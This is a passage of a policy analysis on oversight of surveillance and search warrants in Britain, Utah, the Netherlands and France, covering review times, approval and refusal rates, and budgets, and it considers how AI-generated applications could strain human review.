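But problems can remain unresolved long after inspectors find them. In 2023 the office asked MI5 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, to check their records of USB sticks, laptops and other portable devices. Both agencies were missing a considerable number, though most had encryption or a PIN. According to TechRadar's *GCHQ has apparently lost thousands of storage devices in recent years*, the 2025 report put GCHQ's missing devices in the thousands. The inspectors expressed disappointment at how long the agency had taken to investigate, and they were still pursuing the matter more than two years after the office requested the checks. Some of the devices may hold data that agencies collected with a judge's approval, but that approval could not prevent their loss.

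The same judges approve warrants and support inspections. The reorganisation of October 2024 gave these commissioners a larger part in inspections, so each extra warrant application takes time from checking whether agencies comply with the warrants they already have.

### Communications data: 1,300 requests a working day

Requests for communications data are far more numerous. Typically, the police ask a phone company who holds a certain number or which numbers a suspect called last month. IPCO reports that about 80% of authorisations in 2024 were to prevent and detect crime, and drug offences were the largest group of crimes. Police also use the data to find missing or suicidal people.

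IPCO received 329,098 applications that year, about 1,300 per working day. Its authorising individuals approved 291,345, sent 29,129 back for rework and rejected 65. The authorities withdrew 8,558 before a decision, and one application was still open on 31 December.

The rejection rate of 0.02% therefore greatly understates how often officials intervened. They returned or rejected 9.1% of the applications they decided, or 8.9% of all applications received. Counting every withdrawal as a result of review would raise the share of all applications to 11.5%, but some withdrawals probably had other causes, such as an investigator no longer needing the data.

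| Year | Applications | Share of decisions that were returns | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 226,383 | 10.6% | 244 |
| 2021 | 245,272 | 8.3% | 282 |
| 2022 | 270,842 | 8.1% | 100 |
| 2023 | 301,957 | 7.7% | 117 |
| 2024 | 329,098 | 9.1% | 65 |

Applications rose by 45% over four years in this table, although the report elsewhere gives 31.5%. The share of applications returned fell for three years, then rose in 2024. If staff had coped with the growth by approving requests with less scrutiny, one would expect the share to have kept falling. IPCO attributes the 2024 rise at least partly to more complex applications and a wider definition of communications data. It calls the increase slight, but the number of returns rose by 28% while applications rose by 9%.

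The reasons for the returns show that officials check the substance of applications as well as the form. The most common reason, given 8,320 times, was that the application did not show that the data was necessary. Proportionality came second, at 5,710. Necessity, proportionality and intrusion on bystanders, which all require judgment, made up about a third of the reasons. Many of the rest were problems with dates, accuracy or the link between a phone and a person. Returned applications had an average of 1.6 faults each.

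### How long an official has for each request

IPCO's report does not give the number of authorising individuals, so the time they spend on each request can only be roughly estimated. The whole office spent £10.97 million on pay in the financial year 2024/25, or £34 for each of the 320,539 decisions on communications data. If an hour of an official's work costs £25, a figure chosen only for illustration, £34 would cover 82 minutes. The actual time must be well below that, because the same money also pays the judges, inspectors, lawyers and managers. If half the pay went on these decisions, an official would have about 40 minutes for each.

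A government that wanted human officials to decide 3.3 million data requests a year, about ten times the current number, could probably afford them. The office spent £15.3 million in total that year, so an office ten times the size would cost about £153 million, which would also pay for ten times as many judges and inspectors. The government would have to recruit and train the new officials first. New staff in the authorisations team go through a six-week induction, and experienced colleagues must then help them with difficult cases. At the recent growth rate of about 10% a year, requests would take about 24 years to rise tenfold, but software that wrote the applications could bring that rise much sooner.

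A longer review would still miss a swapped digit in a phone number or other identifier. Such slips caused most of the 1,730 reportable errors that British authorities and phone companies made with communications data in 2024, equal to 0.5% of authorisations. An official who reads a well-argued request about a missing person has no reason to suspect that one digit of the number is wrong. In several cases, the police hurried to help someone in danger and arrived at the wrong address. The Commissioner judged that none of the people disturbed had suffered significant harm.

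For internet addresses, where the risk of a serious mistake is greatest, police make extra checks of each other's work. Software could probably do much of this checking well, because it involves comparing records rather than judging whether the intrusion is justified. But software could also copy a wrong number into a thousand requests before anyone noticed.

### Which requests still reach a judge

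A few communications data requests also go to a judicial commissioner. An authority that wants to identify a journalist's source needs approval from a commissioner, who must find an overriding public interest. IPCO gives the number of these requests in 2024 as 11 in one place and 13 in another, and the commissioners refused none.

In one case, someone phoned a regional newspaper to report the location of two explosive devices. The police asked for data on an hour of the newspaper's incoming calls. The caller might have been a criminal, but any other number from that hour could have belonged to a genuine source, so the request went to a judge, who approved it.

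The UK system sorts requests by the kind of harm at stake. Judges see around one request in 25,000 to 30,000, and the law defines which ones by a feature that is usually visible in advance. Such a line would be harder to draw for AI-driven acts, where the harm may lie in the pattern of selections across thousands of people while no single request looks sensitive.

### The urgent label and its overuse

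The authority that makes a request for communications data also chooses its priority. The grade determines how quickly IPCO aims to decide.

| Grade | Who decides | Target time | Share, April 2024 | Share, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority 1 | The authority itself | Immediate need | Outside IPCO's queue | Outside IPCO's queue |
| Priority 2 | IPCO | Six working hours | 25.1% | 17.7% |
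| Priority 3 | IPCO | End of the next working day | 27.5% | 30.7% |
| Priority 4 | IPCO | End of the sixth working day | 47.4% | 51.6% |

Priority 2 is for urgent operational needs. Its share more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, when it reached a quarter of the requests in IPCO's queue. Staff had to deal with Priority 2 requests first, and routine requests waited longer. Inspectors found that some authorities were misusing the grade, in some cases in breach of the official code of practice.

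Investigators who mark a request as urgent get a quicker answer at no disadvantage to themselves, while other investigators' routine requests wait longer. Some of those other investigators may then mark their next request as urgent too. None of them need be dishonest, since nearly every investigator can think of a reason to want an answer today rather than next week. But once enough requests are marked urgent, reviewers can no longer use the label to decide which to read first.

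IPCO and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British police forces, raised the problem with the authorities. By November the share had fallen to about 18%. The number of Priority 2 requests fell from roughly 6,300 in April to 4,100 in December, though December had fewer requests overall. When the office's inspectors visit an authority, they can compare the grade on a request with the facts of the case, which many approving bodies cannot do. IPCO says it is still scrutinising the matter closely.

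Software could quickly undo that progress. A program set up to obtain data as fast as possible would always choose the highest available grade unless a rule prevented it. IPCO could limit each authority to a certain number of Priority 2 requests, or require a senior officer to sign off each one. It could also grade the requests itself instead of letting applicants choose, perhaps with an AI model, as some developers of coding agents do. Each method could delay data in a real emergency, such as when a force has used up its quota or a request has been graded wrongly.

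Under Priority 1, authorities already approve the most urgent requests themselves, so these requests skip the queue. Authorities counted 345,567 communications data authorisations of all kinds in 2024, about 54,000 more than IPCO approved. The difference includes these urgent requests and many national security requests, which also have their own route. It is only a rough guide to how many requests take these routes, since IPCO warns that the two totals come from different systems and are not directly comparable. If the six-hour target became unreliable, investigators would have a stronger reason to use Priority 1, and fewer requests would be independently checked beforehand.

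### Less money and longer deadlines

IPCO expected demand for communications data to grow by another 8% to 9% in 2025. The Home Secretary allocated the office £15.31 million for the financial year 2025/26, about 4% less than the previous year's allocation. That is almost exactly what the office spent in 2024/25, so it could continue at the same level but had nothing extra for the growth. IPCO also lists eight duties it has taken on since 2017 without additional funding, ranging from oversight of how agencies handle intelligence about detainees abroad to checks on the data agreement with the United States.

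The office has tried to save time through better software and remote inspections. In 2024 it started work on a new system for handling warrants, meant to reduce duplication and errors. Because of the smaller allocation, it had to spread the cost over more years, which delays the expected savings.

Leveson warned that further cuts would probably change the service. The options were fewer or shallower inspections, or more time to answer communications data requests. He can extend those deadlines himself because they are not set in law, but IPCO acknowledges that doing so would probably slow police investigations and harm victims of crime. Longer deadlines would help staff handle uneven arrivals, for example by clearing Monday's requests on a quiet Wednesday, but they would not fix a lasting overload, in which the backlog grows under any deadline.

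The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 allows the Commissioner to appoint temporary judicial commissioners if exceptional circumstances leave too few judicial commissioners to do the work. Parliament first created such a power for the Covid-19 epidemic. The power suits a sudden loss of judges, but a permanent rise in applications probably would not count as exceptional.

In the introduction to his report, Leveson reminded Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, that she had said in opposition that strong powers need strong oversight. The government has not turned against the idea. In November 2026 Jarvis (2026), in *Security Minister speech at the IPCO Conference*, praised the office's staff and called its work essential. IPCO, however, had asked for enough money to do that work as requests increase.

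### What IPCO will let AI do

Late in 2024 the office began to look at how AI tools could help with its own work. It studied the government's guidance, listed where its processes were slow, and picked out a few possible uses. IPCO promised to "keep a human in the loop" and said it would not hand its decisions to AI tools. It also promised an update in the report on 2025. TechRadar and F-News focused their coverage of that report on GCHQ's missing devices and did not mention the pledge to keep a human in the loop.

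The pledge specifies who makes the decision, but it does not set a minimum time for making it or require the official to read the original application rather than a summary. A commissioner with 6.5 minutes for each warrant could keep the pledge by reading a page that an AI tool prepared and then signing. For a judge to remain the one who decides, the office would also need rules on what a person must read before approving a request, and those rules would limit the number of approvals in a day.

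In 2024 IPCO adopted a formal "Scope of Interest in AI", which defines its interest in the AI that other authorities use. Its Technology Advisory Panel helped to write the document, which covers tools that support applications, carry out authorised activity, analyse the resulting data or manage how long an agency keeps it. The scope also includes AI features in ordinary office software. Inspectors now use the document on their visits, paying particular attention to whether AI increases the scale, speed or depth of an intrusion.

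Intelligence agencies' use of data to build AI systems has already led to a disagreement. The 2024 Act lets agencies hold some datasets under lighter rules if people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy in them, and one authorisation can cover a whole category of such datasets. A draft government code suggested that the intended use of the data, such as building and testing machine learning models, could be relevant to whether the lighter rules applied. IPCO agreed but warned that the use might weigh against applying them, depending on what the model was for. Before the new rules took effect, IPCO also raised concerns about how the agencies had defined the categories in their draft applications.

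The inclusion of tools that support applications may prove the most important part of the framework. Officials send back one communications data request in eleven, most often because the applicant has failed to show that the data is necessary. They judge this from the investigator's written justification. If a language model writes the justification, nearly every request could contain a fluent paragraph on necessity, whether or not the investigator had thought about it. Officials would then send back fewer requests, and the figures would look the same as if the police had learned to make better ones. Inspectors could tell the difference by comparing applications with their case files, if there were still enough inspectors to do so.

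## Utah: search warrants approved in a median of three minutes

The review times given above for the US surveillance court and IPCO are upper limits calculated from staffing and caseloads. In Utah, researchers could measure review time directly because police file almost all search warrant applications through an electronic system, e-Warrants. Since March 2017 it has recorded, to the second, when an officer submits an application, when the judge first opens it, when the judge decides and when police carry out the warrant.

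*Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, Harvard Law Review, 2025) is the largest statistical study of warrants so far. It covers 33,465 applications from March 2017 to January 2020, filed by more than 3,200 officers and decided by 119 judges and magistrates.

A search warrant lets police enter a home, draw a suspect's blood or copy the contents of a phone. The officer submits a sworn written statement, called an affidavit, and the judge must find probable cause. This means a reasonable belief that someone has committed a crime and that the search will produce evidence of it. Courts have declined to put a number on this standard. In a 1982 survey, 166 judges gave answers ranging from 10% to 90% when asked how certain they had to be, with an average of about 45%.

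In Utah, an officer seeking a search warrant picks a template and fills in the details, and the system alerts the judge on call by text or email. Each district usually has one judge on call at a time, for a week, two weeks or a month. That judge also handles arrest warrants, protective orders and first decisions on bail. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes*, James Blanch, a judge in the district around Salt Lake City, describes changing his ringtone to something like an air raid siren for his week on call. He approves a warrant by clicking a green thumbs-up.

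### How long judges took

Review time runs from when the judge opens the affidavit to when the judge decides. It includes any time the judge spends editing the warrant or taking a phone call, so the times below are upper limits on how long the judge spent reading.

| Outcome | Applications | Fastest tenth took at most | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 6:47 |
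| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 20:51 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 38:04 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 9:03 |

Times are in minutes and seconds, and the means exclude 17 files that stayed open for more than 60 hours. Judges dealt with 3,684 applications, or 11%, in a minute or less.

Denials took more than twice as long as approvals. In theory a denial could be quicker, since one missing element is enough to deny an application, while approval requires all of them. The study infers that judges expect to approve an application when they open it and slow down only when something looks wrong. Part of the gap may also be the time judges spend giving a reason for a denial, which counts toward the review time.

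Excluding applications that officers withdrew, judges approved about 93% at first submission and 98% eventually. With withdrawn applications included, judges approved 89.9% at first submission and denied 6.2%, and officers withdrew 3.9%. Officers later obtained a warrant for most of the applications that had failed.

The intervention rate on first submissions is therefore between 6% and 10%, depending on how many withdrawals followed a judge's question. The median withdrawn application had been open for six and a half minutes, so judges had evidently looked at many of them. IPCO's officials return or reject 9.1% of communications data requests, and they probably have much longer for each. The legal tests and the applicants differ, but judges can evidently review applications quickly and still turn some down.

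### Whether they read the affidavits

The median approved affidavit had 979 words, and the median approval took 2 minutes 50 seconds. An average adult reads non-fiction at 238 words a minute and would need just over four minutes to read 979 words. Judges may well read faster, so de Figueiredo and colleagues also tried speeds of 350 to 650 words a minute. A substantial share of approvals were too quick even for 650 words a minute, a pace at which people scan for particular words. The researchers conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved.

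They also compared the length of each affidavit with the time the judge took and found a correlation of 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, de Figueiredo says this weak link suggests "a perfunctory reading".

This second piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. Some of the files stayed open for as long as 43 hours, and a few values like that can hide a real relationship in this kind of statistic. When the authors controlled for the judge's background, the district, the time and the type of warrant, every additional 600 words went with about one more minute of review. The medians for different types of crime also rise with length:

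| Type of crime | Approved warrants | Median words | Median time | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle, mostly drink-driving | 6,246 | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
| Property | 593 | 1,149 | 3:22 | 341 |
| Violent | 702 | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
| Vice and morals | 968 | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |
| Other | 2,754 | 1,403 | 3:25 | 411 |

The last column is rough because it divides one median by another, and the table covers only warrants that the study's software assigned to a single type of crime. Still, vice affidavits were about twice as long as motor vehicle ones, and judges spent about twice as long on them.

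Judges also told the authors that they do not need to read every word. Each affidavit contains about 188 words of standard text, as well as a "hero statement" about the officer's training and experience. The authors used a language model to extract only the facts of the case, which had a median length of 465 words. An average reader would need about two minutes to read them, leaving about 50 seconds of the median review to weigh the facts and issue the warrant. The faster half of approvals is more worrying, because many were too quick for an average reader to finish even the facts, although the authors do not say what share.

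### The judges' explanations

The Utah Judiciary, the state's court system, responded to the study in April 2026 with a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). It said that it had told the researchers about inaccurate data and methodological problems almost a year before publication, and that they chose not to make the corrections. The statement as quoted does not identify the errors. According to the courts' own data, judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

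An average of 12 minutes can occur with a median of three. If a judge spends three minutes on each of nine warrants and 93 minutes on a tenth, the average is 12. The paper's own average is nine minutes. In an earlier year of state data, the average was about eight minutes, though judges approved nearly 60% of the warrants in under three. The median describes the usual review better, because files that a judge opened and then left raise the average.

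The data may have a serious flaw. Some judges had complained that the system logged them out in the middle of a review, and if the clock restarted when they logged back on, the recorded times would be too short. The researchers looked for signs of this and found none, but they concede that they probably could not have seen it in the version of the data they received. The state runs the system and could presumably check.

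Judge Todd Shaughnessy gave other explanations for fast approvals to The Salt Lake Tribune several years earlier. An officer may have phoned the judge beforehand to discuss the case. Police may file as many as 70 affidavits for one crime scene, each differing by a sentence or two, and he reads only what is new. He also thinks a judge can read a blood-draw request for a suspected drunk driver in under 30 seconds. The paper tested the last two explanations, along with the possibility that quick reviews of corrected applications had lowered the median.

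| Approved warrants left out | Median time for the rest |
|---|---|
| None | 2:50 |
| Drink-driving warrants | 3:11 |
| Affidavits with about 90% or more of their wording in common with another | 2:38 |
| Resubmissions | 2:53 |

None of these exclusions changes the median by more than 21 seconds. But the paper applies them one at a time, so no published median leaves out all three groups.

Judges approved more than 3,000 warrants within a minute. Excluding drink-driving cases and resubmissions leaves 1,863, and 51% of those had an affidavit that closely resembled another. None of the tested explanations applies to the remaining 900 or so, which make up about 3% of all approvals. The true number could be higher, because a similar affidavit may have gone to a different judge a year earlier, in which case it would not explain the fast approval.

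The phone calls are harder to check because the system does not log them. Judges told the researchers that they rarely speak to an officer before deciding. If a call explained a 20-second approval, nobody could later find out what the judge heard.

Michael Drechsel, a state court administrator, told the newspaper that the important measure was whether judges approve searches without probable cause, not how long they take, and that the courts had seen no sign of such approvals. But the courts would not necessarily see them. Bad warrants usually come to light when the defence moves to exclude the evidence, and Blanch had received two such motions in six years. An older study of 7,500 criminal cases in nine US counties found that defendants tried to exclude physical evidence in fewer than 5% of cases and succeeded in 0.69%. If police search a home and find nothing, there is usually no trial.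 Judges do not routinely learn whether the searches they approved found anything.

### What the authors found when they read the warrants

De Figueiredo and colleagues also read 231 approved warrants chosen at random. As they expected, most were sound, but several had very thin grounds. In one, police had found a stolen gun under a car seat and got permission to take DNA from both people in the car, though they didn't explain in the affidavit what the DNA was for. In another, an officer had good evidence that one internet subscriber was sharing child sexual abuse material, and the judge let him search everyone living at the address. Many more warrants had no address or were hard to understand, usually because the judge had issued the officer's wording unchanged.

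They then read 40 of the 1,863 warrants that judges had approved within a minute. One affidavit had nearly 2,700 words of dense fact supporting a no-knock night-time raid. The judge approved it in 46 seconds, which would mean reading about 3,500 words a minute. Another judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant to search a phone. The officer had filled in the template wrongly and the judge accepted the pre-filled text, a lapse close to automation bias. The finished warrant allowed police to seize "[a] rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector" but named no owner, so on its face it covered any phone of that description. The mistake was probably harmless, but a second reading would catch that sort of mistake.

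These examples do not establish an error rate, and the authors do not estimate one. They could not read the denied applications, because the state deletes them within weeks or months. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how long a proper review should take or what share of applications deserve approval. Utah has about half as many trial judges per person as the country as a whole, so its judges may be under more pressure than most. Máximo Langer, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, noted the missing baseline but still found the authors' concerns persuasive.

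### How much depended on the judge

Review times varied widely between judges, which makes it harder to argue that three minutes is just how long an efficient review takes. The median review time was three minutes or less for about half the judges, two minutes or less for twenty, and about one minute for a few. In the Salt Lake City district, the slowest judges took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. Some judges approved nearly every application, while colleagues in the same district approved fewer than 80%. Most judges refused at least 4% or 5% of applications, so the authors suspect that those who refuse none treat review as a formality.

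Several police officers said they knew which judges to avoid and sometimes held an application until a more favourable judge was on call. This weakens the check that judges provide in a way that the average does not reflect.

De Figueiredo and colleagues found that each additional year on the bench was associated with approvals about 13 seconds faster. To their surprise, judges who had been defence lawyers were more than two minutes faster than others. Former prosecutors were less likely to approve applications. These are correlations among 119 judges, and cases were not assigned to them at random. The researchers also had to infer from the duty rota which judge had refused an application, and in two of the eight districts the rota was too irregular for this.

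### Review was already fast in 1980

Reviews were also short before electronic filing, which suggests that electronic filing did not make them hasty. *The Search Warrant Process*, published in 1985 by Richard Van Duizend and colleagues, was part of a project in seven US cities in 1980. Observers sat in on 84 proceedings in which officers brought their applications to a judge in person. The median proceeding lasted 2 minutes 12 seconds, and 65% took about two and a half minutes or less. That median is shorter than Utah's, although Utah's also includes the time taken to issue the warrant.

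Eighty-four cases is a small sample, and judges may behave differently when observed. Even so, it is hard to attribute the quick approvals to the computer. There is also no clear sign that growing volume made judges faster. Applications in Utah rose from 27 a day in 2017 to 42 a day in January 2020, but the share of warrants that judges approved in under three minutes fell from nearly 60% in the year from April 2017 to about half in the following year.

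Officers used to spend hours travelling to a judge for a signature, but electronic filing lets them apply by filling in a form. The researchers suspect that this contributed to the 16% to 17% annual rise in applications.

Utah's roughly 11,800 applications a year, at nine minutes each, come to fewer than 1,800 hours, or 15 hours per judge if shared evenly, but the work falls on whoever is on call. The Salt Lake City district received about 108 applications a week, which take five and a half hours at three minutes each. At half an hour each, they would take the on-call judge 54 hours, some of them in the middle of the night and all of them on top of bail and arrest warrants. Software could easily produce ten times as many applications, and the judge would then need 54 hours a week to spend even three minutes on each.

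### What the reforms would cost in judges' time

De Figueiredo and colleagues propose several changes but do not estimate the resources they would require. The estimates below use Utah's 11,800 applications a year and 119 judges. The time per case in each row is an assumption.

| Proposal | Judges' time per year |
|---|---|
| More judges, or magistrates who specialise in warrants | 5,900 hours if each application gets half an hour |
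| Panels of three for the most serious warrants | 750 hours for every 500 warrants, at half an hour per judge |
| Approval by a police chief or prosecutor first | None, since police and prosecutors do the work |
| A second judge checks past decisions | 300 hours for ten warrants per judge, at 15 minutes each |
| Judges see their own review times and the results of searches | A few minutes each |

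Spending half an hour on every application would occupy about six judges, each working 1,000 hours a year. Utah has around 150 judges who can review warrants, so this is manageable at the present volume. At ten times the volume, it would take about 60 judges, or 40% of those available.

The paper also suggests that a second judge could watch all of a colleague's decisions live during a randomly chosen hour. The Salt Lake City district gets about two applications every three hours, and the smallest district gets fewer than one a day, so the second judge would often have nothing to watch. Checking past decisions would use the time better, especially if the courts kept the applications they refused, because auditors could then look for wrongful refusals as well as wrongful approvals.

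Some proposals would reduce judges' work. At least six states have banned no-knock raids, several of them after police in Louisville killed Breonna Taylor in her home in 2020. The judge who signed that warrant reportedly signed five no-knock warrants in 12 minutes. The authors support such limits. They doubt that courts will raise the standard of probable cause. They oppose a mandatory minimum review time because officers would wait longer and judges might read no more than before.

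Utah's defence lawyers and the Libertas Institute, a libertarian think tank, had earlier proposed a law requiring judges to show their reasons by highlighting or copying the part of the affidavit that establishes probable cause. The Salt Lake Tribune reported that Brian King, a Democratic state representative, planned to sponsor it, while the courts objected that nobody had shown any violation of rights. If marking the passage took two minutes per warrant, it would take judges about 390 hours a year. Judges would find it hard to do this without opening the facts section, provided they had to find the passage themselves, without a suggestion from the software.

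## The Netherlands and France: approval when operations cannot wait

A police officer in Utah can get a warrant within minutes. Intelligence services usually wait longer, because a minister has to sign first and the requests are secret and often technical. In the Netherlands, a board can block an operation before it starts, but since 2024 the Dutch have replaced some of its approvals with a supervisor who can halt an operation under way. In France, a commission gives the prime minister an opinion on every request, normally within a day.

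### The Dutch board

Before the Dutch civilian intelligence service (AIVD) or its military counterpart (MIVD) can hack a computer or tap a phone, it must get permission from its minister and then from the Toetsingscommissie Inzet Bevoegdheden (TIB). This board has two members with long experience in the judiciary and one technical expert. It checks whether the minister's permission was lawful. The operation must be necessary, proportionate, as narrowly targeted as possible and no more intrusive than its purpose demands, and the request must meet the law's formal requirements.

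Permission usually lasts three months, and each extension goes back to the minister and the board. An operation that runs all year therefore needs four decisions, and some operations run for years.

According to the TIB's 2025 annual report, the board decided 4,615 requests that year, or about 18 per working day. That was 3.8% more than in 2024, when the number rose by over 30%, as Security Management's *Toename inzet bijzondere bevoegdheden door inlichtingendiensten* reports. The board handled about 96% of requests within a week of the minister's permission. If its three members worked full time and all considered every request, they would have at most 24 minutes for each, though legal and technical advisers prepare the decisions. The board had a budget of €2.15 million, or about €466 per request, and 17 people worked there at the end of the year.

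The board found 206 requests unlawful, or 4.5% of the total, up from 3.6% in 2024. The services later submitted amended versions of almost 70% of these, often with a narrower target, and the board approved them. That left 60 requests, or 1.3% of the total, that the services dropped or the board rejected more than once.

British judicial commissioners refused 0.18% of their matters in 2024 and intervened in 1.5%. Their interventions include questions that led to a revised application, which resemble the refusals by the Dutch board, the TIB, that led to one. The TIB's total refusal rate of 4.5% is therefore best compared with the British intervention rate of 1.5%, and its 1.3% rate of refusals without a revised application with the British refusal rate of 0.18%. The TIB is stricter on both measures. One likely reason is that British judges ask whether the minister could lawfully have approved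 the request, whereas the TIB says it weighs every request itself.

Proportionality was a problem in more than half of the 206 cases. The services often wanted to use their powers on people or companies that pose no threat themselves but may hold information about someone who does, and the board accepts this less often than the services would like. Other refusals came from carelessness, such as a missing description of what an earlier operation had produced. These made up just over a quarter of the AIVD's refusals and about 15% of the MIVD's. The board partly blames policy choices, mainly at the AIVD, that reduced internal legal checks. When an agency checks its own requests less thoroughly, the approving body has to do more of the checking.

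### Why the services wanted a faster route

The Dutch already had an urgent procedure. If a service must act within seven days of learning that it needs a power, a minister can give oral permission and the service can begin at once. The service must then send the board a written request "without delay", a phrase the law does not define. In Britain, a commissioner must decide by the third working day. If the Dutch board finds the permission unlawful, the service must destroy everything it collected.

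In July 2024 the TIB and the supervisor complained jointly that in most urgent cases of the previous six months the written request had come too late. The later the request, they warned, the harder it becomes to destroy all the results. According to the CTIVD's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the minister took more than a year to send parliament his reaction, which was that urgent situations vary too much for a precise deadline. The delays have since shortened in most cases, and urgent requests fell from 4.8% of the total in 2024 to 2.9% in 2025, far below the British share of about one in seven. In four cases the board found that the service should not have used the urgent procedure, but it attached no consequences to this.

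The services wanted more than this for operations against foreign state hackers. The government's explanatory memorandum, the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting*, describes massive digital threats from countries such as Russia. The services argued that the ordinary law, passed in 2017, hindered them and that they needed to be fast and agile. If a hacking group rents a new server every few days and the service must ask the minister and the board again for each one, the group may have moved on before the answer comes. The urgent procedure helps little, because it still requires a minister's permission and a full written request each time.

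### What the temporary law changed

The Temporary Act, in force since 1 July 2024, applies mainly to investigations of countries with an offensive cyber programme and expires after four years. It moved some checks from the TIB to the Commissie van Toezicht op de Inlichtingen- en Veiligheidsdiensten (CTIVD), which supervises the services during and after their operations. The CTIVD has direct access to their systems, and the services' staff must answer its questions.

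| Step | Ordinary law | Temporary law |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking a target or tapping its communications | Minister, then TIB | Minister, then TIB |
| Exploring a computer system before a hack | Minister, then TIB | Head of the service, with CTIVD supervision |
| Adding a target's new device or number to a running operation | New request | The service adds it and notifies the CTIVD |
| Technical risks of a hack | TIB beforehand | Known risks to the TIB beforehand, then CTIVD supervision |
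| Exploring cable traffic in bulk | TIB, with reasons for each channel | TIB, without the requirement to be targeted |

The second and third rows address the problem of a hacking group that changes servers. The board still approves the operation against the group, but not each device, so the service can follow the group to new servers without asking again.

Another part of the law covers large datasets, most of which concern people who are not under investigation. A service can ask to keep such a dataset for another year, and the CTIVD can overrule the extension. Because of rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, the law also now requires the board to approve requests to collect traffic and location data in real time.

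If the CTIVD finds that a service has acted unlawfully in one of these areas, it can order the service to end the operation, destroy the data or both. Ministers can appeal against its rulings, and against the TIB's rulings under the temporary law, to the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court.

### How the law has worked

The replacement for prior approval was not ready when the law took effect. The CTIVD had been promised ten extra posts in 2022 but lacked the office space to fill them. It moved into a second building in April 2025 and began full supervision only on 1 October, fifteen months after the law took effect. In the meantime, the services could barely use several of the new powers. The TIB would approve operations only if the CTIVD could supervise them, according to the Dutch government's *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke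 wet* (2025), a review that ministers sent to parliament in December. By then the services had made only three requests that used the power to add devices and numbers, all as a pilot.

According to the review, which cites interviews within the services, the law gave them more speed and agility where they could use it. Ministers also admitted that they had no complete picture. Members of the liberal party D66 asked, in questions published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, what the ministers' optimism rested on, since neither oversight body had reached that conclusion. In its own letter to parliament, the TIB (2025) reported that hacking operations under the law had not produced the significant extra intelligence the services had expected.

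Some approvals became slower, though not those requested under the ordinary law. In a few cases the TIB took more than four weeks, and ministers want a legal deadline for its decisions. The TIB says its rulings used to give the service only the specific reason for a refusal, but must now cover every legal point, even those not in dispute, because a court may review them.

The board received 70 requests under the temporary law in 2025, 1.5% of all the requests it received. It found three of them unlawful, about the same share as for all requests. The defence minister appealed one of these rulings and won in May 2025. The Council of State found that the board had misunderstood the scope of the permission and how the service would reduce the data, and told it to decide again. The appeal corrected a mistake but took up a good deal of the small staff's time. In another of the three cases, the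 MIVD had left known technical risks out of a hacking request. The board noticed because it already knew about them, which suggests one advantage of sending all requests to the same few people.

Stopping an operation that is already running is harder than refusing a new one. In 2025 the TIB expected to reject an extension of an operation that had run for years. An appeal could have interrupted the operation, which the TIB thought undesirable given the international situation, so it suggested that the service apply under the ordinary law instead. It approved that request at once and rejected the other, and the operation continued. The outcome may have been right, but the reviewers had to weigh the consequences of stopping as well as the legality of the request.

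By December 2025, the CTIVD had issued no binding rulings against a service under the law. In its letter on the review, the CTIVD (2025) explains that milder interventions had worked and that the threat of a binding ruling gave them force. This is plausible, but most of its binding supervision had existed for only two months and covered few operations, so the absence of rulings is weak evidence of how it would perform with more cases.

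### Objections to the Dutch approach

The CTIVD supports the move towards supervision during operations, provided that its rulings are binding. It objects to one exception, which lets services give foreign services unexamined data from their exploration of bulk traffic five days after notifying the CTIVD. The CTIVD can advise the minister against this but cannot forbid it. Once another country has the data, the CTIVD cannot check what happens to it.

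Bulk interception also worries the TIB. The services now tap more points on the cables and collect more data streams, but the board still sees little relevant intelligence and a large intrusion on people who are not under investigation.

Some academics questioned the need for new powers. *Factsheet voorgenomen wijzigingen in de Wet op de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten 2017*, which Jansen wrote with a former member of the committee that evaluated the 2017 law, found that the services did not seem to lack any essential powers. But it favoured clearer and simpler rules, in line with the temporary law as far as possible.

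The temporary rules for cyber investigations are also starting to extend to other investigations. After voters rejected the 2017 law in an advisory referendum, the government promised to filter out traffic from popular streaming and download services, such as Netflix and Spotify, before analysts could use it. The temporary law dropped this promise for cyber investigations, because hostile hackers can use such services too. Running two collection systems proved impractical, so in December 2025 ministers announced that they would drop the promise for all other investigations, including those into terrorism. They agreed to wait for a debate in parliament, and the intelligence services must still destroy irrelevant data later.

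The government plans to merge the board and the supervisor in a new law, expected in 2028. Both bodies support this. A single organisation could approve an operation, monitor it, and use what it learned from inspections to decide which parts of the next request to examine more closely.

### France: an opinion on every request

In France the prime minister authorises surveillance by the intelligence services after an opinion from the Commission nationale de contrôle des techniques de renseignement (CNCTR). The commission also inspects the services afterwards, according to a record of the Assemblée nationale. By law the commission has nine members: two deputies, two senators, two members of the Council of State (the highest administrative court), two judges of the Court of Cassation (the highest ordinary court) and a technical expert.

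Under French law, one of the four judges can give an opinion alone within 24 hours. Harder questions go to a panel or the full commission, which has 72 hours. If the commission misses the deadline, the law treats the opinion as given and the prime minister can decide without it.

The commission's opinion does not bind the prime minister. But since 2021, if the prime minister authorises surveillance against that opinion, the commission's president must immediately refer the case to the Council of State. The court has 24 hours to rule, and the surveillance cannot begin until it does unless the prime minister invokes a justified emergency.

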